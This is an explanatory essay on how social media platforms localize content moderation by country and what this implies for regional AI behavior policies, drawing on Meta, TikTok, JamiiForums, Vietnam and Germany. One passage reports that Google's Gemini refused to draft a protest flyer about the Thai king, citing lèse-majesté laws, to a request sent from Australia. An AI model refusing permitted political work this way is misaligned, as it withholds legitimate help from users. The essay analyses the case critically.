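# What Social Media Moderation Across Countries Teaches About Regional AI Behavior Policies

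## What is localization, for a platform and for an AI model?

Content moderation is how a social media company decides, under written rules, which user posts to leave up, show to fewer people or remove. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its competitors have moderated posts for about two decades in countries that disagree about nudity, drugs, religion and what people may say about a head of state. Localization means changing rules, enforcement or an AI model's behavior to fit a country, region or language.

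Companies that build AI models now have a related job, because people all over the world use their chatbots, and governments and users want those chatbots to fit local language, law and custom. A company's behavior policy is its written rules for what its model should say, refuse and do. The Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, studied large language models (the systems behind chatbots) in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The study recommends that AI companies learn from the experience of social media and search companies. The advice is sensible, but companies still have to work out which lessons apply, since the platforms' record holds as many failures as good practices, and some of both may depend on things peculiar to user posts. Which platform practices and failures carry over to setting and auditing regional model behavior?

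### One post on a platform

An imaginary kingdom has a law against insulting the king, and little text exists online in its language. A woman there posts a joke that the king, "the old goat," has opened forty bridges this year and has yet to walk across one. In her language, "old goat" is a fond name for any grandfather.

Suppose the platform's written rule forbids degrading attacks on people but permits mockery of politicians and royalty, so the joke is allowed. The public text of such a rule is usually short, but the people who apply it use a much longer version, according to *Policy Models* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for those who write and enforce platform rules. At Facebook and YouTube, a central policy team writes detailed guidelines so that many reviewers in different places reach the same decision. Automated systems are fast but typically weak on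 context, so the version written for them has to be far simpler.

Next, a person or software has to notice the post. In Facebook's early years, another user had to find it offensive and report it, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Users can still report posts, but Meta's *Detecting violations* says its technology now finds and removes "the vast majority" of violating content before anyone reports it. That claim can only cover violations Meta came to know about.

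The software is a classifier, a program that labels a text or image, for example as hate speech or not. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a classifier predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. While a new classifier still has low confidence, reviewers can make the final call, and their decisions become its training examples. Poor human review in a language therefore leads to poor automation in that language later. The software also acts on posts that match, or nearly match, one already judged to break the rules, so a single wrong decision about the goat joke could take down every copy of it.

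If the system is unsure, the joke goes to a reviewer, a person who decides whether a post breaks the rules and who often works for an outside contractor. Meta says it has over 15,000 reviewers, working in more than 80 languages. Language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and for some types of content the company wants them to handle nine in ten by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. In March, Meta (2026) announced that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. The 98% figure doesn't measure how well the systems work in each language.

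Say the reviewer knows the idiom and leaves the joke up. A ministry in the kingdom then complains that it breaks the law on insulting the king. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* lays out what follows:

1. Staff check the post against the platform's own rules. If it breaks them, Meta removes it everywhere and the process ends.
2. If it does not, lawyers check whether the request is procedurally valid and whether the post really breaks local law. They can reject the request here.
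3. If the request survives, the company carries out human rights due diligence, a structured review of how an action would affect people's rights. It asks whether the law itself meets international standards, whether the order has a legitimate aim, whether a restriction is necessary and whether a narrower one would do. It also weighs outside risks, which include the blocking of its services and the arrest of employees.
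4. If Meta then acts, it hides the post only in the country concerned and notifies the woman who wrote it.

Geo-blocking hides content from users in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere. TSPA's *Regional Considerations* distinguishes two forms. View blocking lets anyone post the content but prevents people in that country from seeing it, while user blocking prevents people in that country from posting it. Both forms require the platform to know where a user is, which it can infer from an internet address, GPS, the home country the user has entered, or the user's habits. A virtual private network (VPN) can defeat either form.

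The last step is appeal, and the route depends on the reason for the restriction. If the platform removed content under its own rules, the user appeals to the platform. If the content was blocked under local law, Meta sends the user to the regulator, which in this kingdom may be the ministry that complained. Appealing to the platform also has problems. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian in November that staff cuts have made it harder for users to get wrong decisions corrected. Meta responds that people can still appeal.

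### One question to a model

Now suppose the same woman asks a chatbot, in her own language, for a joke about the king to tell at a wedding. The company could shape the answer at several points, most of them long before she typed her request. The Oversight Board lists them: choosing and filtering the training data, design decisions during the first round of training, post-training, standing instructions, and automatic guardrails while the chatbot is in use.

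A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and most of the text available is in English. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, reports that about 63.7% of websites are in English, though only 16% of the world speaks it. Most of what the model learns about this king will be what foreigners wrote about him in English. The rest will be what people in the kingdom dared to publish under a law against insulting him, so the law can influence the model even if no one at the company intends it to.

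Next comes post-training, in which the company uses its behavior policy to shape the model's manner, values and refusals. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its policy as the Model Spec and explains it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The policy contains hard rules, which neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. For instance, a default discourages abuse, but if a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally go along. A wedding joke about a king would presumably fall under the defaults too.

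A model may not follow a rule that its developer has written down. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models currently do, and it gives several reasons why models may depart from the text. Training can lag behind a change in the text, can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a setting that training did not include. A request for a joke about royalty in a language with few speakers could well be such a setting.

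The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A company, or a developer building an app on the model, can use it to state the user's country or forbid jokes about the royal family without retraining the model. Finally, filters outside the model can screen the woman's message and the model's answer, and block either one. A behavior policy might not mention these filters. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and other layers.

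The woman may get her joke, or she may get an explicit refusal or an evasive answer, such as a few polite sentences on the history of the dynasty. If the model refuses or evades, she cannot tell which stage was responsible. The Oversight Board encountered this problem when it asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand. The model replied that it could not produce content that criticizes the king or violates lèse-majesté laws, which prohibit insulting a monarch. The Board had sent its queries from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States. A model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it answered as it did, and training text, post-training or a deliberate filter could each have produced this reply.

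### What localization can change

"Localization" can mean three different things, any of which can lead a platform or an AI model to treat the joke about the king differently in the kingdom than in a neighboring republic.

One thing that can vary by country is the rule itself. TikTok moderators told Elswah and colleagues that the platform would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but not if it came from Tunisia. TikTok also let Kenyan users post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts from Tanzanian users. A platform that worked this way could ban jokes about the king in the kingdom and allow jokes about the president in the republic. The maker of a model could do the same with a line in the system prompt. These differences are deliberate, and a company could publish them.

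The accuracy of enforcement can also differ between countries under the same rule, without anyone deciding that it should or any rulebook recording it. Suppose both countries' rules allow mockery of rulers. A classifier trained mainly on English text may misclassify "old goat" as a degrading comparison and delete the joke in the kingdom, while the matching joke about the president stays up because the republic's language has plenty of labeled examples. An AI model can make a similar error, joking about public figures when asked in English but refusing when asked in the kingdom's language.

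The rest of localization is on the surface of the product, in its interface language, tone and examples. The joke might use the king's proper title, or be about bridges where an American version would be about golf. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out a policy of keeping ChatGPT's localization at roughly this level. Under that policy, localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, with a notice wherever the law forces an omission.

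It is not always clear whether a local change affects the surface or the rules. TSPA suggests that where users object to criticism of religion, a platform can show less of it in their feeds instead of banning it, and treats this as a variation in the product. That seems too generous, because an instruction to show certain opinions less in certain countries is a local rule, and for a person whose post hardly anyone sees, the effect is close to removal.

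The three require very different remedies, so it matters which one is happening. If a platform keeps removing jokes about the king, an outsider cannot tell from the removals alone whether the company has adopted a local ban or has a bad classifier. A ban calls for an argument about whether it should exist, while fixing a classifier takes better data and tests in the local language.

### Two kinds of error

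Over-enforcement means removing or refusing what the rules allow, and under-enforcement means leaving up or producing what they forbid. Meta illustrates the tension between them with three nearly identical images. The first carries a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third has two small wording changes that make the headline accurate. Overly aggressive software will delete the third image along with the others, and will remove millions of harmless posts across the platform. Software that is not aggressive enough will treat the screenshot as a new image and let it through.

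Adjusting a classifier's threshold trades wrongful removals for missed hate speech, but a worse classifier makes more of both errors at any threshold. A language can therefore have many wrongful removals and still have a lot of hate speech. In the kingdom, the classifier removes the harmless goat joke but leaves up a vicious local slur for an ethnic minority, which is also an ordinary word for people who cut reeds, because nobody ever labeled an example of the slur.

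Low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labeled data for training AI systems, are the most exposed to this. Tamil and Kiswahili both count as low-resource despite having about 80 million speakers each, and so does Quechua, a group of indigenous languages of the Andes with around 10 million. Elswah and colleagues partly blame technology companies, which have tended to regard speakers of such languages as less valuable customers.

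Their survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries suggests how the two errors can occur together. Of the Tamil respondents, 57.8% had had content removed or restricted, the highest share of the four language groups in the study, and about 82% worried about the spread of hate speech in their region. Neither number is an error rate, because some of the removed posts must have broken the rules and worry about hate speech does not measure how many slurs moderators missed. The evidence on Quechua is less quantitative but shows how harmful posts can stay up. Former moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they worked from policies in Spanish, and that they left up harmful Quechua posts because the terms in them had no Spanish equivalent and so matched no clear violation. Some users chose to post in Quechua for that reason. Yet 42% of respondents in the Quechua group also reported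 removals or restrictions, though some of them post only in Spanish.

An average over all languages can hide such a pattern. In Meta's latest tests, which Harrison Dupré also reports, its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10 percent more violations. The employees who spoke to The Guardian said the same systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts can be true if the improvement is mostly in the languages for which Meta has the most data.

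## Did platforms use one rulebook or many?

Some platforms have one rulebook and others have many. Meta, X and YouTube apply largely the same rules in every country. TikTok changes some rules by region, while JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, has people from each country review that country's posts. Elswah and colleagues compared the platforms and call these approaches global, local and multi-country, respectively.

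Companies keep most of their instructions to reviewers secret, so the researchers relied on people who had worked with them. Over 18 months they studied Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed 69 people, including reviewers, company policy staff, activists, academics and content creators. They held five focus groups with 25 users and creators in the Maghreb, then switched to individual interviews for the other languages. They also held four roundtables with 39 specialists in computing and language, and surveyed 562 users, whom they recruited through local partner organizations and offered $10 for taking part.

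The survey's respondents are not a random sample. In the Maghreb, for instance, most were women between 25 and 35. The account of the rules comes from the interviews, sometimes with very few people. For the Arabic part of the project, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) draws on interviews with six reviewers and six current or former employees of four platforms. Their descriptions are specific, but a reviewer may misremember a rule or describe one that has since changed.

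### One set of rules for everyone

Company staff gave Elswah and colleagues several reasons for using the same rules everywhere. Platforms handle millions or even billions of posts a year, and one policy is easier to apply at that scale. Two people in different countries who post about the same event get equal treatment. A company can tell an authoritarian government that it has no local version to edit. Mistakes are also easier to find and correct in a single text, and reviewers said one policy was easier to learn.

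A former policy employee at one of these companies told Elswah, "It's simpler for the company to have one version of a policy," and said the easiest choice is to make that version strict enough for a major market such as Europe. According to TSPA, larger platforms commonly do this as long as the strict rule is uncontroversial elsewhere. For example, many platforms bar children under 13 worldwide because American law restricts collecting their data without a parent's consent.

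This makes the argument about government pressure less convincing. A company that adopts Europe's rule everywhere has let governments influence its policy, though only the governments of large markets. Meta's list of dangerous organizations and individuals is a clear example. A former employee told Elswah that Meta built the list by combining official lists from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and that any bias came from those lists. Elswah and colleagues leave open whether uniform rules keep governments out.

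Meta tells readers to treat the US English version of its rules as the primary document because it is the most up to date, according to *Community Standards* (2026), a page on Too Long Didn't Read, a site that tracks changes to company policies.

A uniform rule can be too strict for one country and too loose for another. Elswah (2024) points out in *How to Moderate Cleavage on Social Media?* that women sing and dance bare-breasted in South Africa's yearly Zulu reed dance, which breaks many companies' nudity rules. Reviewers in the Maghreb, by contrast, complained that they had to approve images that an American platform allowed but that they considered immodest by local standards.

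Platforms' hate speech rules long omitted caste, the hereditary social ranking found across South Asia. These rules usually list protected characteristics, such as race and religion, and forbid attacks on people because of them. Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because policies written in the US did not list caste. The largest platforms' policies now do. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organization, found in 2021 that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had all added caste in the previous two or three years, many years after entering the Indian market. It also found that many platforms' forms for reporting a post still offered gender and race but not caste. Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, lists caste.

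Adding caste to the written rules did not ensure that platforms removed caste slurs. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025) quotes a Tamil journalist who said that platforms sometimes remove misogynist slurs in Tamil but never caste slurs, even though activists had supplied lists of them. This is one person's account, and she has good reason to be angry, but other interviewees agreed that companies had neglected the problem. Meta now has a rule on caste, so its remaining failure is probably in enforcement. The same gap in the rules has reappeared on newer platforms. The advocacy group Equality Labs has had to ask Bluesky, a rival to X, to make caste a protected category, according to The News Minute's *Bluesky needs better content moderation to tackle casteism, Islamophobia*.

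The Quechua policy had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, so it contained words and concepts for offensive speech that had no relevance in Quechua. It also missed harmful Quechua terms. The reviewers were sometimes the only people available who knew the language well, but they had little power to change the text.

Platforms with global rules make some local adjustments. They may alter a policy temporarily for an election, a coup or a natural disaster. Meta's regional teams also compile a separate list of slurs for each country. This seems a sensible compromise, because the rule against slurs stays the same everywhere while the words that count as slurs vary. In the imaginary kingdom, such a list could include the local word for reed cutters, with a note on when it is an insult. But someone has to keep the list current. A policy lead at an American platform told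 the Center for Democracy & Technology that the company considered whether it had adequate resources for a language mostly when there was a crisis.

### Different rules for different regions

In 2024, when Elswah interviewed its Arabic reviewers, TikTok divided the Middle East and North Africa into three groups of countries:

- **MENA 1:** Lebanon, Egypt, Palestine and Syria
- **MENA 2:** Sudan, Yemen and the Gulf countries
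- **MENA 3:** Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Libya

Each group had its own slur list, policies and cultural rules. The ban on women in short sleeves applied only in MENA 2. TikTok had recently merged MENA 1 with MENA 2, and Elswah does not report which dress rule it kept. If a single rule now covers both, the merger has either held women in Cairo and Beirut to the Gulf's standard or given women in the Gulf some more freedom. The rules could be so detailed that one reviewer of Arabic videos told Elswah he had to measure how many centimeters of cleavage were visible.

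Some of TikTok's local rules allowed more than a uniform policy would. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) quotes a Kenyan reviewer who described an exemption for cultural practices that allowed women to appear bare-breasted and covered in red ochre at a ceremonial dance. TikTok also treated khat differently in Kenya and Tanzania. Another reviewer explained that Kenya regards the plant as a cash crop, whereas Tanzania does not accept it. That reviewer was describing the beginning of the project, and TikTok may have changed the rule since.

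According to Elswah's interviewees, TikTok localized its rules partly to win users in the Global South by being less restrictive. This may have worked, since users in the Maghreb told Elswah and colleagues that they found TikTok friendlier than American platforms. But they valued it mainly as a place for politically sensitive material on which local and Western opinion differ, so their trust is poor evidence that they want regional dress codes.

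These regional differences made the reviewers' work harder. With 20 seconds to a minute for each video, they had to remember where it came from and which interpretation applied there. Many forgot, and several could not recall the differences even when researchers asked about them. Experienced reviewers wrote their own guide for new colleagues because the official policies were so unclear. An AI company could avoid much of the memory problem by giving the model the right country's rules with each request, though the model might still apply them badly.

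Localization went better where reviewers could talk to the people who wrote the rules. Elswah and colleagues place Reddit, Quora and the Indian platform ShareChat in the local group for Tamil. A Tamil moderator at one online forum said the company first translated its English policies, then discussed the gray areas with its moderators and changed the policy where necessary. Another forum moderator published an announcement whenever many users were breaking the same rule, so people learned what the rule meant in practice.

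At an Indian social media company, a junior Tamil employee adapted the policy documents. The company's policy lead told the Center for Democracy & Technology that Tamil users could not criticize Periyar, a social activist whom many in South India revere, though the same criticism was acceptable in other Indian languages. The policy lead thought nobody had ever written this rule down. A Tamil user could not have found it in any published policy, and an outside auditor could have found it only by testing posts or asking staff.

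### Reviewers from each country

JamiiForums, which is changing its name to JamiiAfrica, is an East African nonprofit that combines journalism with moderation, according to the newsletter New_ Public. It has Rwandans review posts from Rwanda, and does the same for other countries, because Kiswahili varies between them. "Shoga," for example, can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. Software removes only spam, insults and posts that several users have reported. A person then checks the reported posts and makes the final decision.

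Elswah and colleagues found that digital rights activists praised the results. The method is expensive, though, and the companies with the most money to hire local reviewers also have the most countries to cover. JamiiForums has about three million daily users, so nobody knows whether the method would work for a platform the size of Facebook.

The researchers describe JamiiForums' approach as tailoring policy to each country's norms and laws. But one team member told Elswah that it often refuses state officials' removal demands, because its reviewers know the local context and understand why the officials are complaining. This knowledge helps them resist the government's version of local norms. TikTok's reviewers followed local rules on what to remove, but they often came from another country.

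That independence is limited when a company's staff and license are within the government's reach. On September 6, 2025, weeks before a general election, Tanzania's communications regulator suspended JamiiForums for 90 days, saying it had published material that misled the public and defamed the president. The platform disagreed but complied, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tanzanian authorities suspend online forum for 90 days, weeks ahead of election* (2025).

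### What the companies say about their rules

TikTok's public statements offer little evidence that it uses regional rulebooks. In 2025, TikTok told the parliament of Jersey, a British island dependency, that its Community Guidelines "apply to everyone and everything on our platform." In a filing with California's attorney general covering late 2025, TikTok wrote that it works to apply its rules consistently in over 70 languages and that it consults regional advisory councils about policy.

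TikTok and its reviewers could both be right. TikTok could have one public rule against revealing clothing but give reviewers different private instructions for Tunis and Riyadh. It could then truthfully say that the same guidelines apply to everyone, while a user in Riyadh would have no way to learn that short sleeves break them. TikTok may also have changed its practice since the reviewers spoke in 2024. According to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), new guidelines took effect in September 2025, and TikTok has announced that another set will replace them on September 24, 2026. Outsiders can't tell from these updates whether the private regional instructions still exist.

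Meta, by contrast, has one set of rules, so it can correct a mistake everywhere at once but can also introduce one everywhere at once. Its recent changes show that risk. On January 7, 2025, Meta revised its Hateful Conduct policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In April, the Oversight Board decided a case about posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. According to Meta's page on the case, the Board also recommended several steps concerning the January changes, as part of Meta's continuing human rights due diligence. By then the new policy had been in place for more than three months.

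Reviewers use a longer version of the policy, which Meta usually keeps secret, according to the British newspaper The Independent. The public text does not include exactly what changed in that version. Meta also planned to enforce the policy more through users' reports and less through its own detection. The same change could have uneven effects, because reporting seems to work better in some languages than in others. In the Kiswahili survey, about 46% of people who had reported a post said the platform acted. Among Tamil respondents who had reported a post, about 63% were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the response.

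### Whose norms are local?

The best argument for local rules is that no neutral rulebook exists. In Brookings' *History explains why global content moderation cannot work*, the historian Heidi Tworek traces the platforms' nudity rules to American attitudes. Facebook began to write more systematic terms in 2008, after disputes over photographs of breastfeeding mothers. Europeans have historically worried less about nudity and more about hate speech and violence. When Instagram removes a Berlin actor's nude scene or a Zulu dancer's performance, it is therefore applying American norms to people in other countries. Tworek concludes that local implementation is inevitable.

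But Tworek's history shows a problem with enforcing local norms. In 1873 the US Congress passed the Comstock Act, which stopped the Post Office from delivering "obscene" material, including information about contraception. Mary Ware Dennett, a campaigner for women's suffrage, was fined in 1928 for distributing *The Sex Side of Life*, though the fine was overturned after an appeal from the American Civil Liberties Union. A platform enforcing American norms that year might well have removed Dennett's work while other Americans were fighting for the right to read it. Norms often change because people break them in public, which is harder to do if platforms remove every violation.

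TikTok's clothing rule has the same defect. A woman in the Gulf who films herself in short sleeves may be rejecting the norm that the platform enforces against her, and she is as local as the people who want her to cover up. Elswah and colleagues warn that local rules can suppress posts about women's rights, politics and LGBTQ people in this way. They don't count such removals, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it can happen even when reviewers apply the rules correctly, and perfect enforcement would remove more of these posts.

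In the imaginary kingdom, grandparents may find any joke about the king shameful while their grandchildren tell such jokes at weddings. If a company tells its chatbot to respect local norms, someone still has to decide which generation's norms to follow. On platforms, an employee with no particular mandate has sometimes made that choice, as with the rule about Periyar. That rule is odd because Periyar became famous for attacking the caste system, which was itself a powerful local norm.

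In other cases governments have claimed the right to decide which national values platforms must respect. Senegal demanded assurances about content contrary to "national values" before it restored access to TikTok in 2024, according to We Are Tech Africa's *TikTok Steps Up Content Moderation in Africa*. Hivos, a Dutch development organization, reports that Tanzania's regulator accused JamiiForums of failing to moderate posts offensive to the president and contrary to national values. The regulator's idea of national values may not reflect the views of Tanzanians who criticize the president.

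Much of the disagreement between global and local approaches comes from confusing knowledge of a place with obedience to its customs. The history of caste on social media shows the difference. Platforms failed Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, because the people writing the rules knew too little about India. Following Indian custom would not have helped, since, as the Centre for Internet & Society notes, people have long used custom and religious texts to justify abuse of lower castes. A better global rule did help, at least as written, by adding caste to race and religion on the list of protected characteristics for everyone, though platforms still need people who know Tamil to recognize the slurs.

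It also matters whether a local rule permits more or forbids more. Allowing ceremonial nudity in Kenya lets Kenyans show their own traditions, and a Kenyan who dislikes it loses little. Banning short sleeves in the Gulf silences one side of an argument. This suggests that a company should require a much stronger reason for a local ban than for a local exemption. The distinction has limits, because an exemption for abuse that some people consider traditional would mostly hurt the people being abused.

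Elswah and colleagues propose a participatory approach, in which users in each region help shape the rules and can challenge local norms that violate human rights. That is better than leaving the choice to a junior employee or a ministry, but consulting users won't resolve their disagreements about the king. Platforms can avoid making a regional rule for some disputes by letting users choose what they see. TSPA gives the example of Google's SafeSearch, which lets each person filter out explicit results. A similar setting could let the grandparents avoid jokes about the king without taking them away from the grandchildren. It would not help with a caste slur, which can harm the person it targets even if only other people read it.

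## What did platforms do when governments demanded local rules?

A setting that hides jokes about the king from the grandparents won't satisfy a ministry that wants to hide those jokes from everyone in the kingdom. Unlike an offended user, a government can also fine a platform, slow it down, block it or arrest its employees. When a government demands something that the platform's own rules don't require, the platform can refuse, go to court, geo-block the post, remove it worldwide or leave the country. The table shows what users might lose under each choice if the post were the goat joke.

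| Response | Users in the kingdom | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Keep the joke, but lose the whole service if the government blocks it | Lose touch with people in the kingdom if it does |
| Go to court | May wait a long time, and may lose the joke anyway | Usually lose nothing |
| Geo-block | Lose the joke | Keep it, but an exile's posts no longer reach readers at home |
| Remove worldwide | Lose the joke | Lose it too, because of another country's law |
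| Leave the country | Lose the service, unless a VPN still reaches it | Lose touch with people in the kingdom |

A company that refuses a government's demands risks being blocked in that country, so refusing is easier for a company that is already blocked. Iranian authorities block X, and X has removed nothing in response to their legal demands, according to *Iran*, a page of X's transparency report. A company can also choose to leave a country, which has much the same effect on users as a block. In 2010, Google closed its censored search engine in mainland China and sent users to its Hong Kong site.

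Platforms sometimes block content even when they plan to challenge the order in court. In August 2020, Thailand's digital minister threatened Facebook with legal action over alleged insults to the monarchy. Facebook soon blocked Royalist Marketplace, a group critical of the monarchy, but said it would challenge the order in court, according to Amnesty International's *Let Us Breathe!* (2021).

Governments sometimes demand that platforms remove content worldwide. Meta says in *Global restrictions* that it strongly opposes such demands and appeals them wherever it can. But when Meta acts on a report that an ad or Marketplace listing breaks local law, it removes the item everywhere and leaves it out of its published counts.

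Geo-blocking has become the usual compromise for ordinary posts. It at least limits the effect of a country's law to that country, whereas some AI models reflect restrictive laws in their answers to users everywhere.

### Vietnam slows Facebook down

Vietnam's Decree 72, which took effect in 2013, prohibited "opposing the State" online and several equally vague offenses. A new decree replaced it in 2024. A cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2019 also required companies to remove content within 24 hours of an official request. Amnesty International found no requirement for a judge to approve these requests.

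Facebook usually resisted demands to block posts in a single country, two people at the company told Reuters (*Facebook Agreed to Censor Posts After Vietnam Slowed Traffic, say Sources*, VOA). It agreed to censor posts in Vietnam after state-owned telecommunications companies took its local servers offline for about seven weeks, starting in mid-February 2020. The outage worked so well because the servers stored copies of Facebook content close to its users, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Without them, people in Vietnam had to fetch that content through international cables, which became so overloaded that other internet traffic slowed as well.

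State media blamed the outage on undersea cable maintenance. Meanwhile, Facebook was negotiating, and the servers came back once it promised to restrict "significantly more" content. One of the Facebook sources said the company would still not comply with every request. Mark Zuckerberg personally decided to comply, according to three anonymous sources in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

Facebook restricted almost 2,000 items in Vietnam under local law in 2018, 77 in the second half of 2019, and 834 in the first half of 2020, so the pressure raised the number from an unusually low level. The longer trend is more worrying. Meta restricted over 3,200 items in the first half of 2024, including a report that Vietnamese officials faced accusations of sexual assault in New Zealand, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024). In the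 second half of 2025 it restricted over 5,300, according to Meta's *Vietnam*.

Amnesty International interviewed 14 activists whose posts or videos Facebook or YouTube had restricted in 2020. One was Truong Chau Huu Danh, a journalist with almost 150,000 followers, who posted about 15 times on an alleged corruption scandal. Facebook hid four of the posts in Vietnam and gave him no way to appeal. Nguyen Van Dai, a human rights lawyer living in Germany, had 15 posts restricted within about three months. He could still read them in Germany, but he used Facebook mainly to reach people in Vietnam, so the block removed most of their value to him.

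Nguyen Van Trang, an activist in Thailand, said that from May 2020 Facebook restricted all his posts that named either of two senior Communist Party politicians. He and his colleagues began to censor themselves to protect the access they still had. Amnesty International chose these people because they had lost content, so their cases cannot show how often critics in general lost content.

In 2023, two former employees told The Washington Post that Meta kept an internal list of party officials whom users could not criticize, according to Free Speech Project's *Vietnam demands Meta and other platforms use AI*. Such a list would explain Trang's experience. A reprint of the story in the Sun Journal adds that staff used the list when they assessed the government's requests. If the employees are right, Meta had one public rulebook but also a secret local rule, much like the unwritten ban on criticizing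 Periyar in Tamil.

Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024) found that the companies complied with very few of Vietnam's requests for users' data, and that most of them stored sensitive data outside the country. This probably matters more to an activist's safety than whether a post stays up, because the police can use the data to find the post's author.

Vietnam has since tightened the law. From July 1, 2026, platforms must remove content within 24 hours of a request, or six hours in urgent cases, and foreign companies must store data such as IP addresses and account names in Vietnam (Alam, 2026, *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect*). Facebook, YouTube and TikTok have consistently complied with over 90% of Vietnam's removal requests, according to Alam.

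Meta can still refuse some demands. In August 2026, the Ministry of Public Security told it to block 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and political organizations abroad. Meta's *Case studies* reports that the company temporarily hid 23 in Vietnam and took no action on the other 77. The same month, the ministry demanded that Meta adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based platform, to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta found that the posts broke none of its rules, but it kept certain topics off the Trending Now list in Vietnam so that Threads would remain available there. Meta did not block the posts, and people in Vietnam could still search for them, so a count of blocked posts would not include this kind of restriction.

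### Germany sets a deadline

From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms with more than two million users in the country to decide complaints about potentially illegal posts within 24 hours, according to Tworek's history for Brookings. The process did not depend on a ministry sending lists of posts. The law covered 22 German speech statutes, many of them long dormant, and platforms that failed to comply faced fines.

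Under this arrangement, a company makes the first decision on whether a post is a crime. It has a reason to remove too much, because leaving up an illegal post can be costly, while wrongly removing a legal one usually costs it nothing. Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House, a nonprofit that studies political rights, told Alam that Vietnam's short deadlines have the same effect.

Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security has used the resemblance to its advantage by comparing the country's cybersecurity law to the European Union's Digital Services Act in its newspaper. A researcher at the rights group ARTICLE 19 told Alam that the comparison was inaccurate because the laws differ in purpose, scope and safeguards. The researcher is right, so a platform can't judge a demand by its form, since two laws can set the same 24-hour deadline even if one of them protects the ruling party from criticism.

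European demands can also be narrow. Under the EU's rules on terrorist content, X withholds material in the EU within an hour of a valid order. It did so for three accounts and 12 posts in 2025, according to its *TERREG Report 2025*.

Germany's law also made platforms publish how many complaints they received, which led to a dispute over what to count. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for reporting only some of them. Facebook had mostly counted complaints that came through a special form for the law, leaving out those users made through its ordinary reporting tool.

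### Removals that the statistics miss

A similar gap affects government requests everywhere. When a government reports a post that breaks Meta's own rules, Meta counts it with the posts that users or software reported. The published count of government restrictions therefore covers only posts that broke local law but not Meta's rules.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, for example, asked Meta in August 2026 to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles. They included news reporting, political satire and posts that the authorities considered offensive to religion. Meta removed 92 worldwide for breaking its own rules and geo-blocked the other 91. Only the 91 belong in the count of local restrictions. Outsiders know about the 92 removals only because Meta chose to publish the case.

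A removal prompted by a government report may be proper. An account that sells fake medicine should be removed no matter who reported it. But platforms don't catch every violation, and a government can report its critics' violations while ignoring those of its supporters. A rule that a platform enforces mainly when a government complains works much like a local rule, even if its text is the same worldwide.

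Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, publishes the missing distinction between content removed for breaking the company's own policies and content removed solely because a government demanded it. In the first half of 2025, 85% of government demands led to the first kind of removal and 4% to the second. If Automattic published only the second figure, it would appear to have resisted nearly every demand. The sample is small, at 171 demands, and more than half came from Russia, so the proportions at Meta may be very different.

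Some pressure comes without an official request. The Intercept (2020) described a Facebook group of thousands of Vietnamese police, soldiers and party loyalists that worked to get dissidents removed from the platform. Their complaints would count as ordinary user reports. In July 2026, Vietnamese users who called for a boycott of the property developer Vingroup said that Threads was removing their posts for violating its terms. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether officials, the developer's supporters or a classifier triggered those removals.

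Even the restrictions that Meta does count are hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) counts over 84.6 million items restricted worldwide under local law in the second half of 2024. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 27 million for the same period a year later. Almost all of the 27 million were automatic blocks on gambling content in Indonesia, where the law obliges Meta to find and block such content itself, so the drop doesn't show that political censorship fell by two-thirds. Only about 24,000 of the Indonesian restrictions followed reports from the communications ministry, according to Meta's *Indonesia*. The 5,300 items restricted in Vietnam are a tiny fraction of the total.

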